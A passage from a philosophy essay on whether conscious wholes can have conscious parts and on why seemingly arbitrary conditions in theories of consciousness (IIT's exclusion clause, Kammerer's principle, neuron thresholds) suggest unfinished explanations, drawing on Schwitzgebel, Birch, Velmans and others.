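The most direct way to deny that the country is conscious is to adopt an anti-nesting principle, which forbids conscious wholes with conscious parts. Putnam's rule against swarms of bees was one, and Schwitzgebel points out that Putnam never said why a swarm could not feel pain. In *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, an essay on whether ants and their colonies could both be conscious, Roelofs recalls Block's further objection that the rule, taken literally, might imply that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites feel no pain. A more charitable version would forbid only conscious parts that play a crucial role in making the whole conscious. That version allows the parasite's host to be conscious, but it still rules out conscious antheads if their insects feel anything.

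IIT's exclusion clause is another anti-nesting principle. It says that among overlapping systems, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Tononi has defended it by appealing to Occam's razor, which advises against positing more entities than necessary, and by arguing that it seems absurd that a third mind would arise when two people talk. Schwitzgebel finds the second defence odd because Tononi grants a photodiode a tiny amount of experience, so it is unclear why he would deny any to a conversation.

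He also objects to the appeal to Occam's razor. He asks whether a hydrogen atom is an unnecessary extra once we have admitted a proton and an electron. Roelofs makes the same point about a table. It does nothing beyond what its top and legs do together, yet few people would call it extravagant to believe in tables. If the razor doesn't count against wholes in general, it is unclear why it should count against conscious ones.

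Schwitzgebel also imagines an election with so many ballot measures, organised in such a way, that the electorate becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. Under IIT, all the voters would then lose consciousness at once, while continuing to talk and behave as usual. A single postal vote could make the difference, because the electorate either is more integrated than a voter's brain or is not. Real elections probably wouldn't have this effect, since votes flow mainly one way, from voters to counters, and Albantakis and colleagues stress that one-way connections greatly reduce integration. But the objection requires only a possible electorate, and IIT does imply that some arrangement of people would have this effect.

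### Kammerer's refined principle

The philosopher François Kammerer tries to keep what is attractive in these rules without their odd results. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes an exception that a materialist can add to any functional theory. Suppose a whole has an organisation that would normally be enough for some conscious state. It nevertheless lacks that state if one of its parts plays a role that meets two conditions:

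- **Condition A.** To play the role, the part must have conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or should do.
- **Condition B.** If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organisation sufficient for the conscious state.

A group is not conscious if it acts like a conscious being only because its members think about the group. This rule excludes the United States, since Americans think about their country and it could not act as it does if they didn't. It doesn't exclude the antheads, whose insects have no thoughts about the mammoth they live in. Nor does it exclude a person whose neurons have been replaced by tiny intelligent creatures, because ordinary neurons could do the same job.

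Kammerer applies the principle to particular states as well as to whole beings. Suppose the tiny creatures in someone's head keep making that person talk about a theorem too difficult for any human. The person would still see, hear and feel as before, but on this principle would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem, because only the creatures understand it.

Kammerer also gives a reason for the principle. Kammerer holds that we attribute consciousness to something partly to explain its behaviour, and that we should not do so where the mental states of other subjects already explain that behaviour. For example, we don't attribute feelings to a puppet once we have seen the puppeteer. This reason makes Kammerer's principle much less arbitrary than Putnam's rule. If we changed condition A to require that the members have conscious thoughts about the weather, Kammerer could explain why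 the exception would no longer be justified. Those thoughts wouldn't explain why the group behaves like a single agent.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has met, but he is not persuaded. He notes that it allows some groups of people to be conscious, which was his main point. It may even allow the United States to be conscious, because ordinary thoughts about "the United States" probably don't represent exactly what he has in mind, which includes residents and their computers but not the land or unharvested crops.

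His strongest objection concerns the word "requires" in condition A. In the example, Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds through which the group sees part of an ocean trench. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view of the trench. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that thought to continue. The feeds and everything the group does and says stay the same all week. Yet on one reading of "requires", the group's visual experience disappears on Wednesday and returns on Thursday.

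Kammerer could reply that Leo's job does not require thoughts about the group, since he did it on Monday without them. Schwitzgebel answers that a stricter reading might make the condition almost impossible to meet. According to standard functionalism, one can break any task into steps so simple that none requires consciousness. Kammerer therefore has to choose a reading somewhere in between, and his puppet principle doesn't determine which one.

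Schwitzgebel also doubts the principle itself. If we shouldn't attribute consciousness to a whole when its parts explain its behaviour, human consciousness is in doubt too, because cells and molecules can in principle explain what people do. Kammerer could limit the rule to cases where other minds explain the behaviour, but he would need a reason for the limit. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. It is far easier to say that an army landed where it did because that gave it the clearest route to the capital than to say what moved each general, sergeant and private.

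The comparison with cells seems less damaging than Schwitzgebel suggests. A second mind looks redundant in the puppet case because the puppeteer has beliefs about the puppet, whereas cells have no beliefs about what the person should do. But a mind can be redundant as an explanation and still exist. To rule that out, Kammerer would have to show that experience occurs only where we need it to explain behaviour, and neither the puppet case nor Occam's razor shows that.

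### Where IIT's exclusion clause comes from

Proponents of IIT can say that their exclusion clause is not arbitrary, because it follows from the theory's axioms. Tononi and Koch present the theory's postulates as derived from axioms about experience, one of which is that experience is definite. Someone who wakes up in a bedroom sees the whole scene in front of them, not just its left half, and doesn't also see the wall behind their head. The matching postulate is that the physical system must be a definite set of units, which includes some units and excludes the rest.

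Definiteness alone does not settle which set of units is conscious, so Albantakis and colleagues rely on the principle of maximal existence: "what exists is what exists the most." In one of their examples, three units interact. One unit alone has an integrated information of 0.06, that unit and a second have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair has the most, so it is the conscious system, and the overlapping candidates do not exist as systems in their own right. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which applies IIT to free will, says that the principle gives a sufficient reason for an entity to have the border it has. The paper combines this with other principles to conclude that each unit can contribute its causal power to only one such entity.

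This is a better defence than Putnam gave his rule, for two reasons. The theory uses the same principle elsewhere, to settle which cause and effect a system specifies and whether its units are molecules, neurons or something larger. The clause also does a poor job of excluding embarrassing cases, so it is less likely to have been added for that purpose. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that simple rings of switches satisfy the clause. Each switch turns on if an odd number of switches are on among itself and the next two clockwise. If a ring has at least eight switches and the number of switches is not a multiple of three, the whole ring is more integrated than any of its parts.

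The current theory uses one measure to decide which system is conscious and another, capital Φ, for how much consciousness that system has. Mayeux proved that when all N switches are on, Φ is at least 2^(N²/8) × 2⁻ᴺ/(2N) − 1, with N²/8 rounded down. This lower bound is about 27 million for 20 switches and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. A computer checked every step of the proof. The result gives no reason to think that the exclusion clause rules out Aaronson's grid or similar systems.

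But suppose we delete the clause, so that every set of units with some integrated information has its own experience. Some of Tononi's earlier work did allow conscious systems to overlap. The axiom doesn't forbid this, because a person's experience can have a definite border even if another system that shares some of the same neurons has an experience with a different border. Moon (2019) also finds the relation between the axiom and the postulate unclear.

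Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, makes the point with an example from Tononi and colleagues, in which a pianist sees their hands and a blue book but does not also experience the scene in black and white. Blackmon replies that this may be true of the pianist, but it doesn't show that no part of the pianist's brain is having the black-and-white experience. Several overlapping subjects could each introspect and report finding no others.

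The argument therefore depends on the principle of maximal existence. Albantakis and colleagues reason that if having the most integrated information is why a set of units exists as one system, it is also why overlapping sets do not. A critic can reject this premise and say that having some integrated information is reason enough to exist, just as a small hill on the side of a mountain is still a hill.

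Blackmon adds that the clause makes consciousness depend on comparison, like being the most attractive person at a party, which can change when someone else walks in. According to IIT, part of a conscious brain region is not conscious in its own right, because the larger region is more integrated. But an exact duplicate of that part, fed the same signals by simple timed devices, could belong to no larger system with more integration. IIT implies that this duplicate would be conscious, although the two are physically identical and do exactly the same things. This is hard to reconcile with the axiom that experience exists for the system itself, which is the theory's reason for requiring a system to act on itself.

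Blackmon also cites evidence from the Wada test, in which doctors anesthetize one hemisphere and then the other before some brain operations. One patient recalled looking at objects and having no words for any of them while the left hemisphere was anesthetized. Blackmon argues that the hemisphere still awake must have noticed the loss, and that it could do so only if it had itself been conscious before, when it was part of a larger conscious brain. Proponents of IIT can answer that the conscious system shrank to one hemisphere and later grew back. Blackmon objects that the hemisphere would then be remembering experiences it never had. But it could have kept traces of what the whole brain experienced, just as people remember their childhoods even though their brains have changed greatly since. The Wada test therefore seems compatible with both views.

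Panpsychists might also value exclusion because they need a rule for when tiny minds combine into a larger one and when they remain a mere collection. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, argues that exclusion could supply this rule, and that panpsychists who find it in conflict with the rest of their view might modify it instead of abolishing it. This motive doesn't close the gap between the axiom and the postulate, so exclusion is best described as a clause with a real but disputed reason behind it.

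### When the charge is unfair

A condition can look arbitrary merely because its reason is unfamiliar. Mayeux's theorem excludes rings whose size is a multiple of three. Its proof requires a ring's present state to determine its past, and this fails in exactly those rings. In a ring of six, for example, the pattern on, on, off, on, on, off has exactly two lit switches in every group of three neighbours, so all the switches are off at the next step. They are also off at the next step if they all start off, so the all-off state could have come from either pattern. A critic who read only the theorem's statement would miss this reason, and many clauses in theories of consciousness are justified several pages away from where they are defined.

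The opposite mistake is to accept a justification just because it is technical. The critic should restate the reason in plain words and check that it favours the actual clause over the variant. The reason for cutting a system at its weakest point passes this check, but the axiom of definiteness fails as an argument for exclusion because it fits the variant with overlapping systems equally well.

Critics can also ask for too much. Kammerer concedes that his principle may still seem arbitrary to some extent, because one can always ask why a whole is conscious in this case and not in that one. He points out that people can ask this about any physical account of experience, which is what Chalmers calls the hard problem. A critic who treats every unanswered "why" as a failure will fail every theory, so the test will no longer help anyone choose between them. It is fairer to ask why a theory includes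 this clause and not a slightly different one, given its account of experience. Leo's case fairly raises this narrower question for Kammerer, since it compares days that differ only in what keeps one man at his desk.

A vague boundary doesn't make a clause arbitrary either. A theorist might have a good argument that experience requires flexible learning and still be unable to say exactly how flexible the learning must be. The argument explains why flexibility matters and why a cistern clearly doesn't qualify, even if it doesn't settle whether some worms do. The minimum of a million neurons is arbitrary even though it is exact, because nothing explains why the boundary is there.

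## Why an arbitrary condition suggests an unfinished explanation

An arbitrary condition can still be true, as the law about six-layered cortex would be if only mammals were conscious. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) distinguishes discriminative theories, which give criteria for deciding which systems are conscious, from explanatory theories, which say why or how a mechanism gives rise to consciousness. The law about cortex could be a perfect discriminative theory and explain nothing. But there is also an argument that a condition without a reason is probably wrong or incomplete:

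1. When something happens only under an odd-looking condition, scientists have often found a deeper account from which the condition follows.
2. The conditions in theories of consciousness come mostly from studies of humans, so their odd details may be accidents of the sample.
3. An arbitrary condition has many near variants with equally good support, so each of them deserves only a small share of their joint credence.
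4. If theorists add a requirement only to escape an unwelcome result, they have given no reason to believe it.
5. Therefore an arbitrary condition probably needs either a deeper explanation or a correction.

### Iron at 770 °C

Iron can stay magnetised by itself only below about 770 °C, nickel below about 355 °C, and cobalt below about 1,115 °C. Before anyone could explain these limits, a law that iron stays magnetised only below 770 °C would have looked as arbitrary as a law that consciousness requires a minimum number of neurons.

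Physicists can explain such limits with the Ising model, which Albantakis cites as a successful toy model. It represents each atom as a point on a lattice that is either up or down and interacts only with its neighbours. Suppose two neighbours have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they don't. Alignment then saves energy, while heat flips atoms at random. Let m be the average alignment, which is 0 if half the atoms point each way and 1 if they all agree. If each atom has z neighbours, and we treat every neighbour as having the average alignment, then

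m = tanh(zJm / kT)

T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. The function tanh x is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows. The equation always has the solution m = 0, meaning no magnetism. It has a positive solution only if the right side rises faster than the left near m = 0, which requires kT to be less than zJ. So the metal can stay magnetised only below the temperature zJ/k. The exact limit is lower, because real neighbours fluctuate around the average, but in this model it still depends only on J, k and the lattice.

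The interaction between atoms explains why magnetism has a temperature limit and why that limit differs between metals. Below the limit, aligned atoms keep one another aligned, and above it they can't. A minimum number of neurons for consciousness would stop being arbitrary if a theorist could describe a process that sustains itself above that number and dies out below it, and could explain how the process relates to experience. Workspace theorists have part of such an account, since they think a signal in the brain tends either to fade or to spread suddenly. That might explain why broadcasting has a threshold, but it doesn't explain why broadcasting should feel like anything.

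In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for a grantmaker, Luke Muehlhauser investigates which animals might be conscious and finds the same gap in every theory he examines. He borrows a story from Graziano about a boy at a magic show who claims to know how the trick works, and explains that the magician makes it happen. Graziano uses the story to criticize an early theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, which linked consciousness to neurons that oscillate in synchrony. Synchrony may make signals more reliable, but Graziano asks why more reliable signals should come with an inner feeling. Muehlhauser thinks this is too harsh, because Crick and Koch did more to connect their model with experience than Graziano allows, but he agrees that they stopped too early.

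As a test, he proposes describing the theory to a team of engineers and asking whether they would have a good idea of how to build a robot that is conscious and says so because it is conscious. A requirement of at least a million neurons would give the engineers a minimum number of parts but no guidance on what to do with them.

The history of magnetism only partly supports the argument. People could measure an iron bar's magnetism above and below 770 °C, so they knew the limit was real before they could explain it. Nobody has measured experience above and below a proposed minimum number of neurons. A deeper account might explain that minimum or show that it doesn't exist.

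### Overfitting to humans

A model overfits when it includes accidents of the sample as part of the pattern. A chemist who had tested only iron might conclude that magnets must be able to rust, and would need to test nickel or cobalt, which are magnetic but don't rust, to discover the mistake. Consciousness researchers can't run a comparable test, because they can check their theories only against people who report their experiences.

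Suppose ten features are present in all of a person's conscious states and absent from all of their unconscious processing. A theorist could require all ten for consciousness, but any selection of one or more would fit the data equally well, and there are 1,023 such selections. Experiments can reduce this number by separating some of the features, but those that occur together in every subject will still fit equally well.

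In *The Co-Evolution of Matter and Consciousness*, the psychologist Velmans (2007) describes how this could mislead researchers. People take in far more information than they can act on with one pair of hands and one pair of eyes, so their brains have to suppress most of it. Velmans suggests that experience may accompany neural representation naturally, and that attention merely releases some representations from inhibition. In that case, to be conscious of information, humans would need elaborate machinery for selecting and broadcasting it, but simpler animals might not. A frog's visual system seems to respond to just four things: lasting differences in brightness, moving edges, small moving spots and a general dimming of the light. Perhaps a frog sees those four things without needing a workspace.

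This is speculation, because Velmans does not show that inhibition prevents experience itself rather than just preventing a person from using or reporting it. But if he is right, a theorist who made broadcasting a universal requirement would have mistaken a solution to a human problem for the basis of consciousness.

Worries about overfitting are not a reason to prefer simple conditions either. A chemist who had tested only iron would also be wrong to conclude that all metals are magnetic. Likewise, if the human evidence can't show that a feature is necessary for consciousness, it can't show that consciousness is possible without it.

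### Twenty possible cut-offs

Suppose we are 0.4 confident that consciousness requires some minimum flexibility in learning. We measure flexibility on a scale from 1 to 20 and have no reason to prefer one cut-off to another. Each of the twenty cut-offs then gets a credence of 0.4 / 20 = 0.02. Even if learning is what matters, a theorist who insists on level 12 has probably chosen the wrong number.

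Each theory in this family has a sharp cut-off, but because we don't know which theory is right, our credence that an animal is conscious should rise gradually with its score. If a bee scores 12, it meets the twelve lowest cut-offs, so the family contributes 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 to the probability that the bee is conscious. If a worm scores 3, the contribution is 0.06.

The tiny credence in an exact cut-off depends partly on our choice of twenty levels, which may itself seem arbitrary. With 200 levels, each cut-off would get only 0.002, although the bee, now at level 120, would still get 0.24. Any precise claim is less probable than a vaguer one that it implies. But we should divide the 0.4 equally only while we have no reason to prefer one cut-off. If a well-supported theory predicted level 12 on the twenty-level scale, as we can predict a metal's limit from the strength of the coupling between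 its atoms, most of the 0.4 would go there.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, raises a related problem by supposing that exactly one property in a series is consciousness, where each property requires a slightly larger workspace than the last. If something crucial changes at that property's workspace size, we should expect to find evidence of it. Otherwise, we have no reason to care about that property more than its neighbours.

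### Requirements added to escape a result

Albantakis says theorists might rule out consciousness in simple systems by requiring, for example, a minimum size, a threshold of complexity or biological material. She calls adding such a requirement, when it explains nothing more, "unscientific if done merely to avoid an uncomfortable implication".

The word "merely" is important because scientists have sometimes been right to add an assumption to rescue a theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury, but never found the planet they had named Vulcan. Both proposals were meant to avoid an unwelcome result, but astronomers could test them by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be. By contrast, a requirement that a conscious system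 have at least a million neurons predicts nothing new about anyone who can report an experience, since all such people have billions.

If we can trust the judgement that cisterns feel nothing, a theorist can cite it as evidence that some requirement excludes them. But the judgement supports every requirement that excludes cisterns, whether it concerns size, life, learning or language, so the theorist still has to explain the choice. Albantakis's rule is also easy for integrated information theorists like her to follow, because they already accept that very simple systems can be conscious. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is harder to follow for theorists who find that idea absurd.

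### Identities that need no explanation

The argument so far assumes that there is a reason to find, but a physicalist can deny this by comparing consciousness with water. Water is H₂O, so it makes no sense to ask why H₂O is always accompanied by water. If consciousness is a certain pattern of activity, it may also make no sense to ask why that pattern is accompanied by experience. Albantakis herself quotes Robert Lawrence Kuhn's view that a complete theory must make an identity claim of this kind.

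Many physicalists hold a version of this view called a posteriori or type-B materialism. Birch (2022) explains in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* that they accept that nobody can deduce facts about experience from physical facts by reasoning alone. In an influential version, they attribute this to our having two very different sets of concepts for the same facts, rather than to an ingredient of the world that the physical facts leave out.

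This is a good answer to the question of why a mechanism M brings experience with it, but it doesn't tell us why we should identify experience with M rather than with a near variant. John Dalton thought that water was HO, with one atom of each element. Chemists eventually settled on H₂O, partly because two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen. The identity of water with H₂O needs no further explanation, but chemists had reasons for choosing that formula over HO.

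Birch doubts that type-B materialists can find similar reasons. Suppose scientists agree that in humans a certain functional property, F, always occurs with a certain neural mechanism, N. F might be entry to a global workspace, and N the activity of particular cortical cells that achieves it. An octopus could have F without N. Following the philosopher David Papineau, Birch argues that nothing in our concept of consciousness determines whether it refers to F or N, since every experience we have picked out in ourselves has both. Type-B materialists also can't appeal to the idea that experience is private or indescribable, because they regard many such beliefs as mistakes.

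Carruthers compares this with someone who calls certain areas "that sort of neighbourhood". If two features always occur together where she lives, we may not know which one she means. We could show her places abroad that have only one of them and see whether she describes them the same way. But nobody can try out an octopus's states from the inside, and Carruthers thinks there is no fact about what a person would say if they could.

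The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests that the word refers to whatever explains the successful predictions people make with it. For example, if I consciously see something, I am more likely to remember seeing it. Birch replies that F and N explain this equally well, F in terms of cognition and N in terms of neurons. But he thinks Shea's idea may help with the choice between a workspace in general and a workspace with all the human details. The right description would include just enough of the architecture to explain how consciousness is linked to memory and imagination. That would give theorists a reason to choose one level of detail, although they would still be relying on links found in humans.

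If Birch is right about F and N, the question of why consciousness is F and not N has no answer, so a theory isn't incomplete for failing to answer it. But this leaves it unclear whether many animals are conscious. In an experiment Birch describes, pygmy octopuses injected with acid groomed the wound, and later preferred a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. If such an animal has F without N, there may be no fact about whether it felt pain. Birch finds this troubling because he thinks conscious interests deserve higher moral priority.

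*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) argues that the field is stuck because researchers assume that a complete theory must say when a physical system gives rise to experience. Experiments rarely settle disputes about what consciousness is, as opposed to what it does. A theorist who drops the assumption can do useful work on perception and report without stating any condition that could be arbitrary, but then cannot say whether an octopus feels pain.

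### Laws with unexplained constants

A dualist, who thinks that experience is something beyond the physical world, can also deny that an arbitrary condition needs a reason. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik summarises Chalmers's proposal that consciousness may be fundamental, as space-time is in general relativity. Physicists don't derive space-time from anything deeper in that theory. They also measure the strength of gravity but can't explain why it has that value. If basic laws connect brains with experience, those laws might contain numbers that nobody can explain.

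This defence works better for some conditions than for others. The gravitational constant appears in a simple law about mass and distance, and if it were slightly larger, orbits would be slightly different. A rule that experience requires at least a million neurons would be a basic law about cells that have a complicated structure and a long history, and one cell would make the difference between some experience and none. Physicists can also measure gravity with many kinds of object, whereas nobody can vary the number of neurons and check where experience stops.

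A basic law is more plausible if it mentions something simple, such as information or causal connection, though Chalmers recognises that such a law may also cover thermostats. Dualists can defend unexplained constants on grounds of simplicity more easily than they can defend an unexplained requirement for cortical layers.

### Words with untidy edges

Tomasik thinks being conscious is like being a table. A piece of furniture with four legs and a flat top is clearly a table. A flat rock on a beach is a less clear case, since people having a picnic might use it as one. Once we know what the rock is like and how they use it, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is really a table. Tomasik says the same of minds that resemble ours in some ways but not others. On this view, we can draw a definite boundary around consciousness if we accept that its exact position is arbitrary.

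Tomasik also chooses to define conscious emotions as the physical processes he cares about morally. Many people will object that an octopus's pain doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. He can reply that the processes in the octopus exist whatever we think of them, and that we decide only whether to call them pain. His critics find this second claim hard to believe, because they don't seem to be wondering how to use a word when they wonder whether the octopus is in pain.

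Muehlhauser expects a milder result, in which the science of consciousness looks more like the science of life than the science of water. He imagines one group that holds water sacred and another that holds life sacred. When chemists discover H₂O, the first group has only a few awkward cases to settle, such as heavy water. Biologists give the second group an 800-page textbook on metabolism, growth, reproduction and much else. If its members count everything that grows and reproduces as alive, they have to include some crystals. If they require living things to reproduce without help, they exclude the cuckoo yellowjacket wasp.

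He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on the origin of mammals, which evolved over millions of years from reptile-like animals called therapsids. Suppose we list ten differences between the two groups and count an animal as a mammal if it has at least five. Dennett asks "why ten instead of six or twenty", and points out that under such a rule, some mammals would have therapsid mothers and some therapsids would have mammal mothers. Dennett thinks we should stop looking for a first mammal.

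Biologists can explain mammals fully without identifying the first one. If consciousness is similar, a critic who demands a reason for an exact cut-off has misunderstood the subject. But biologists can also explain that the typical features of mammals occur together because mammals inherited them from common ancestors. A theorist who argues that consciousness has no exact boundary should give a similar explanation of the clear cases.

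A comparison with steam engines gives another reason to be patient with conditions that look arbitrary. A piston steam engine needs a boiler, a cylinder, a piston and valves that open at the right moments. These parts have to work together, so a machine without a piston isn't a slightly worse piston engine. Some designs are borderline, but no smooth series of cases connects rocks to engines. Someone who didn't know how the engine worked might find the list of parts arbitrary, and might suppose that every hot or moving thing was a steam engine to some small degree.

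If consciousness is like a steam engine, the right condition may be long and peculiar, and we may not see the reason for it until we understand the whole mechanism. The comparison supports the argument's first premise, that odd conditions often have deeper explanations, but it also gives theorists a reason not to replace an odd condition with a simple one too soon. It doesn't show that consciousness is like an engine. We know what a steam engine is supposed to do, but theorists disagree about whether consciousness does anything comparable.

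### Sharp lines and borderline experience

Animals seem to differ by degrees in learning, memory and everything else that theorists connect with consciousness. If a sharp line is drawn anywhere in such a series, we can ask why it isn't one step further along. Schwitzgebel sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious systems and the rest, or there are borderline cases in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a system has experiences.

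Schwitzgebel argues that people who take a broadly scientific view of consciousness, and reject the two extremes, should accept borderline cases. Most theories make consciousness depend on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information is available in the brain or how long a memory trace can last. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* gives the example of an AI system that makes information available to some of its processes and not to others. Its workspace would be only partly global, and its architecture would not determine whether that was enough for consciousness.

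A defender of sharp lines can reply that gradual changes sometimes have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes. But Schwitzgebel points out that freezing changes many properties of water at once, including whether it can support a coin. If consciousness began as abruptly, we would expect memory, attention and self-knowledge to change abruptly too, and studies of sleep and anaesthesia don't always find this. If consciousness can begin while almost everything else stays the same, it seems to make very little difference to what we think and do.

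Perhaps the line is sharp but crossing it changes very little. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view, because having one penny is definitely different from having no money, though a penny buys almost nothing. Iron is an example of how this is possible in principle. In the simple model above, m is only about 0.17 when the absolute temperature is one per cent below the limit, and about 0.017 when it is a hundredth of one per cent below. However, the limit is perfectly sharp only in an idealised, infinitely large piece of metal.

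Schwitzgebel objects that no animal seems to have only a tiny amount of experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and Chalmers followed it as far as thermostats. The argument is persuasive but not decisive, because people process much more visual detail than they consciously see, and a lizard might also process a great deal and experience very little of it.

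Other philosophers find borderline experience inconceivable. Michael Antony argues that to understand a vague concept, we have to be able to imagine a series of cases running through the borderline. We can do this for baldness by removing hairs, but we don't know what to remove gradually from an experience. Jonathan Simon argues that no description of a case would make it clear to a competent speaker that it was a borderline case of experience. Falling asleep isn't a clear example, because a drowsy experience is still an experience, and there might be a precise moment when experience stops.

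Schwitzgebel replies that these critics demand the impossible when they ask what a borderline state is like. There is nothing that it is definitely like, so anyone who succeeds in imagining an experience has imagined the wrong state. He compares the critics to a pupil who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3i sheep. This seems a fair reply to the claim that borderline cases are impossible, but it doesn't show that they exist. Schwitzgebel's argument that they do exist relies on the gradual basis of consciousness and the difficulties of the other options.

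Muehlhauser thinks an all-or-nothing view of consciousness is less attractive in light of patients who can move and speak when prompted but otherwise do almost nothing, though this evidence is weak. One such patient, a 35-year-old woman, lay silent in hospital but followed people with her eyes and repeated sentences on request. After recovering, she said her mind had been "empty" and she had had "nothing to say". But she also remembered following conversations, so she may have been definitely conscious with very little on her mind.

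A theorist who accepts borderline cases does not have to defend an exact cut-off. Some animals' status then becomes unclear, but Birch considers this a mild problem because few living species are likely to fall in the gap. The indeterminacy between F and N is much more serious, since it could affect birds, fish, insects and octopuses. Schwitzgebel is less convinced that this indeterminacy exists. He thinks our examples of experience share one obvious property, and that only its borders are unclear.

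### Consciousness without a beginning

Velmans draws a more radical conclusion from the difficulty of saying where consciousness begins. He divides theories into discontinuity theories, on which consciousness appeared at some point in the history of the universe, and continuity theories, on which it has accompanied matter in some form from the beginning. Discontinuity theorists disagree about whether it began with language, large brains or learning, but he thinks they all have to answer the same question: "What switched the lights on?" He knows of only arbitrary answers, so he finds continuity more elegant.

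Continuity theorists don't have to say when experience began, but they can't explain why matter has experience at all. Velmans replies that this is no more mysterious than the existence of matter, energy, space and time. Continuity theorists also have to say which collections of matter have an experience of their own. Schwitzgebel calculates that if every combination of particles counted, each particle in a person's body would belong to about 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. Panpsychists who want fewer conscious systems have to draw a line between combinations, and one can again ask whether that line is sharp or vague.

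Velmans also moves quickly from the fact that nobody has found a good criterion to the conclusion that none is needed. Someone who reasoned this way about magnetism might have decided that a bar of iron at 900 °C was still slightly magnetised by itself. The bar has no magnetism of its own at that temperature, because its atoms no longer line up. But that person would have been right that some magnetism remains in the iron, since each atom is still a tiny magnet.

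Michael Tye's theory has a similar structure. Tye finds it hard to deny that consciousness is vague, because its physical basis is vague, but he finds it just as hard to imagine a borderline case. He therefore proposes that all matter has a basic property, consciousness*, which has no borderline cases. In his view, an animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in roughly the way workspace theorists describe, and this arrangement does have borderline cases. Schwitzgebel objects that Tye adds a new property to all of nature to meet a demand we should reject, that we be able to imagine borderline cases of consciousness. Physicists have better evidence for magnetic atoms than Tye has for consciousness*, because they can measure the magnetism of a single atom.

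## Checking the condition against evolution

Human brains meet the condition for consciousness, whatever it is, and natural selection produced human brains. So a theory should make it unsurprising that selection produced systems that meet its condition. Suppose a theorist holds that experience requires six layers of cortex, although five would perform all the same functions. Selection acts on effects, so it could not have favoured six layers over five for those functions, and on this theory our ancestors probably became conscious by luck.

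In *Consciousness and its hard problems*, Lacalli observes that few theories of consciousness specify evolution's role, and that many in effect treat it as irrelevant. He pictures evolution as a wheel that turns once per generation. An animal's experiences affect its behaviour, its behaviour affects how many offspring it leaves, and the offspring inherit the genes that build the circuits behind those experiences. Selection can therefore refine experience only if it is linked to behaviour.

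### Three ways to pass

A condition passes most directly if meeting it is useful to the organism. A workspace, for example, might let an animal apply everything it knows to a new problem. Catherine Wilson, a philosopher who regards consciousness as an adaptation of animals, thinks that pain is useful only to creatures that can move away from what harms them, so she doubts that corals feel pain.

A condition can also pass without being useful itself, if it accompanies something that is. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy in which balls fall through holes that get smaller at each level. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects the green balls, but because of their size. Similarly, human blood is red because of the iron compound that carries oxygen, and the colour itself does nothing for the circulation.

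By-products like this are common, so the condition itself should not have to be useful. Dessalles and Zalla (1996), in *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, consider the human chin, which appeared because the face and jaw shrank. They deny that experience is this kind of by-product, because it accompanies the analysis of sensory input too systematically to be incidental. This is a weak reason, since redness accompanies human blood just as systematically and is still a by-product. But a theorist who appeals to by-products still has to name the useful feature and explain why the condition comes with it. The theorist with the six-layer law could do this by showing that any cortex large enough to be useful grows six layers.

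Dessalles and Zalla also propose a use for experience. They think its qualities label mental states, so that an animal can tell situations apart and learn about each. For example, people use vivid detail to distinguish something they remember from something they imagined. But Dessalles and Zalla recognise that selection might have favoured the neural mechanism behind the labels and not the experience.

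The condition can otherwise pass only by holding almost everywhere. Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, points out that weight is good for animals because it keeps them on the ground, but selection did not produce it, since everything with mass has weight. Selection produced only the range of weights that suits an elephant or a mouse.

Panpsychists can say the same about experience. If it is present throughout nature, evolution didn't have to create it, and it is no surprise that we have it. Tononi and Koch object that panpsychism doesn't explain why consciousness evolved. Their objection is fair for human experience, because even if every particle has some experience, something must explain why a person has a single, rich one. A panpsychist who states a condition for having such an experience must check that condition against evolution too.

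A theory that requires only feedback also passes easily, since bodies contain many feedback loops. The condition therefore challenges arbitrary theories most and does little to rule out promiscuous ones.

### One design in a thousand

Suppose evolution could have given our ancestors any of 1,000 brain designs, all equally good for survival. According to theory A, consciousness requires a peculiar structure that only one of these designs has. According to theory B, it requires a solution to a common problem, and half of the designs contain that solution. If we don't yet know which design we have, the probability that we would be conscious is 0.001 on theory A and 0.5 on theory B. Our consciousness therefore favours B by a factor of 500. Even if we had started out 90 per cent confident in A and 10 per cent in B, our confidence in A would fall below 2 per cent.

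The numbers are invented, and nobody can count the brain designs open to evolution. Neuroscientists have also already looked at the human brain, which complicates the argument. A lottery with 1,000 numbered tickets shows why. You learn that you have won, but not which ticket you hold or how the organisers chose the winners. Perhaps only number 418 wins, or perhaps all even numbers do. Your win favours the even-number rule by a factor of 500.

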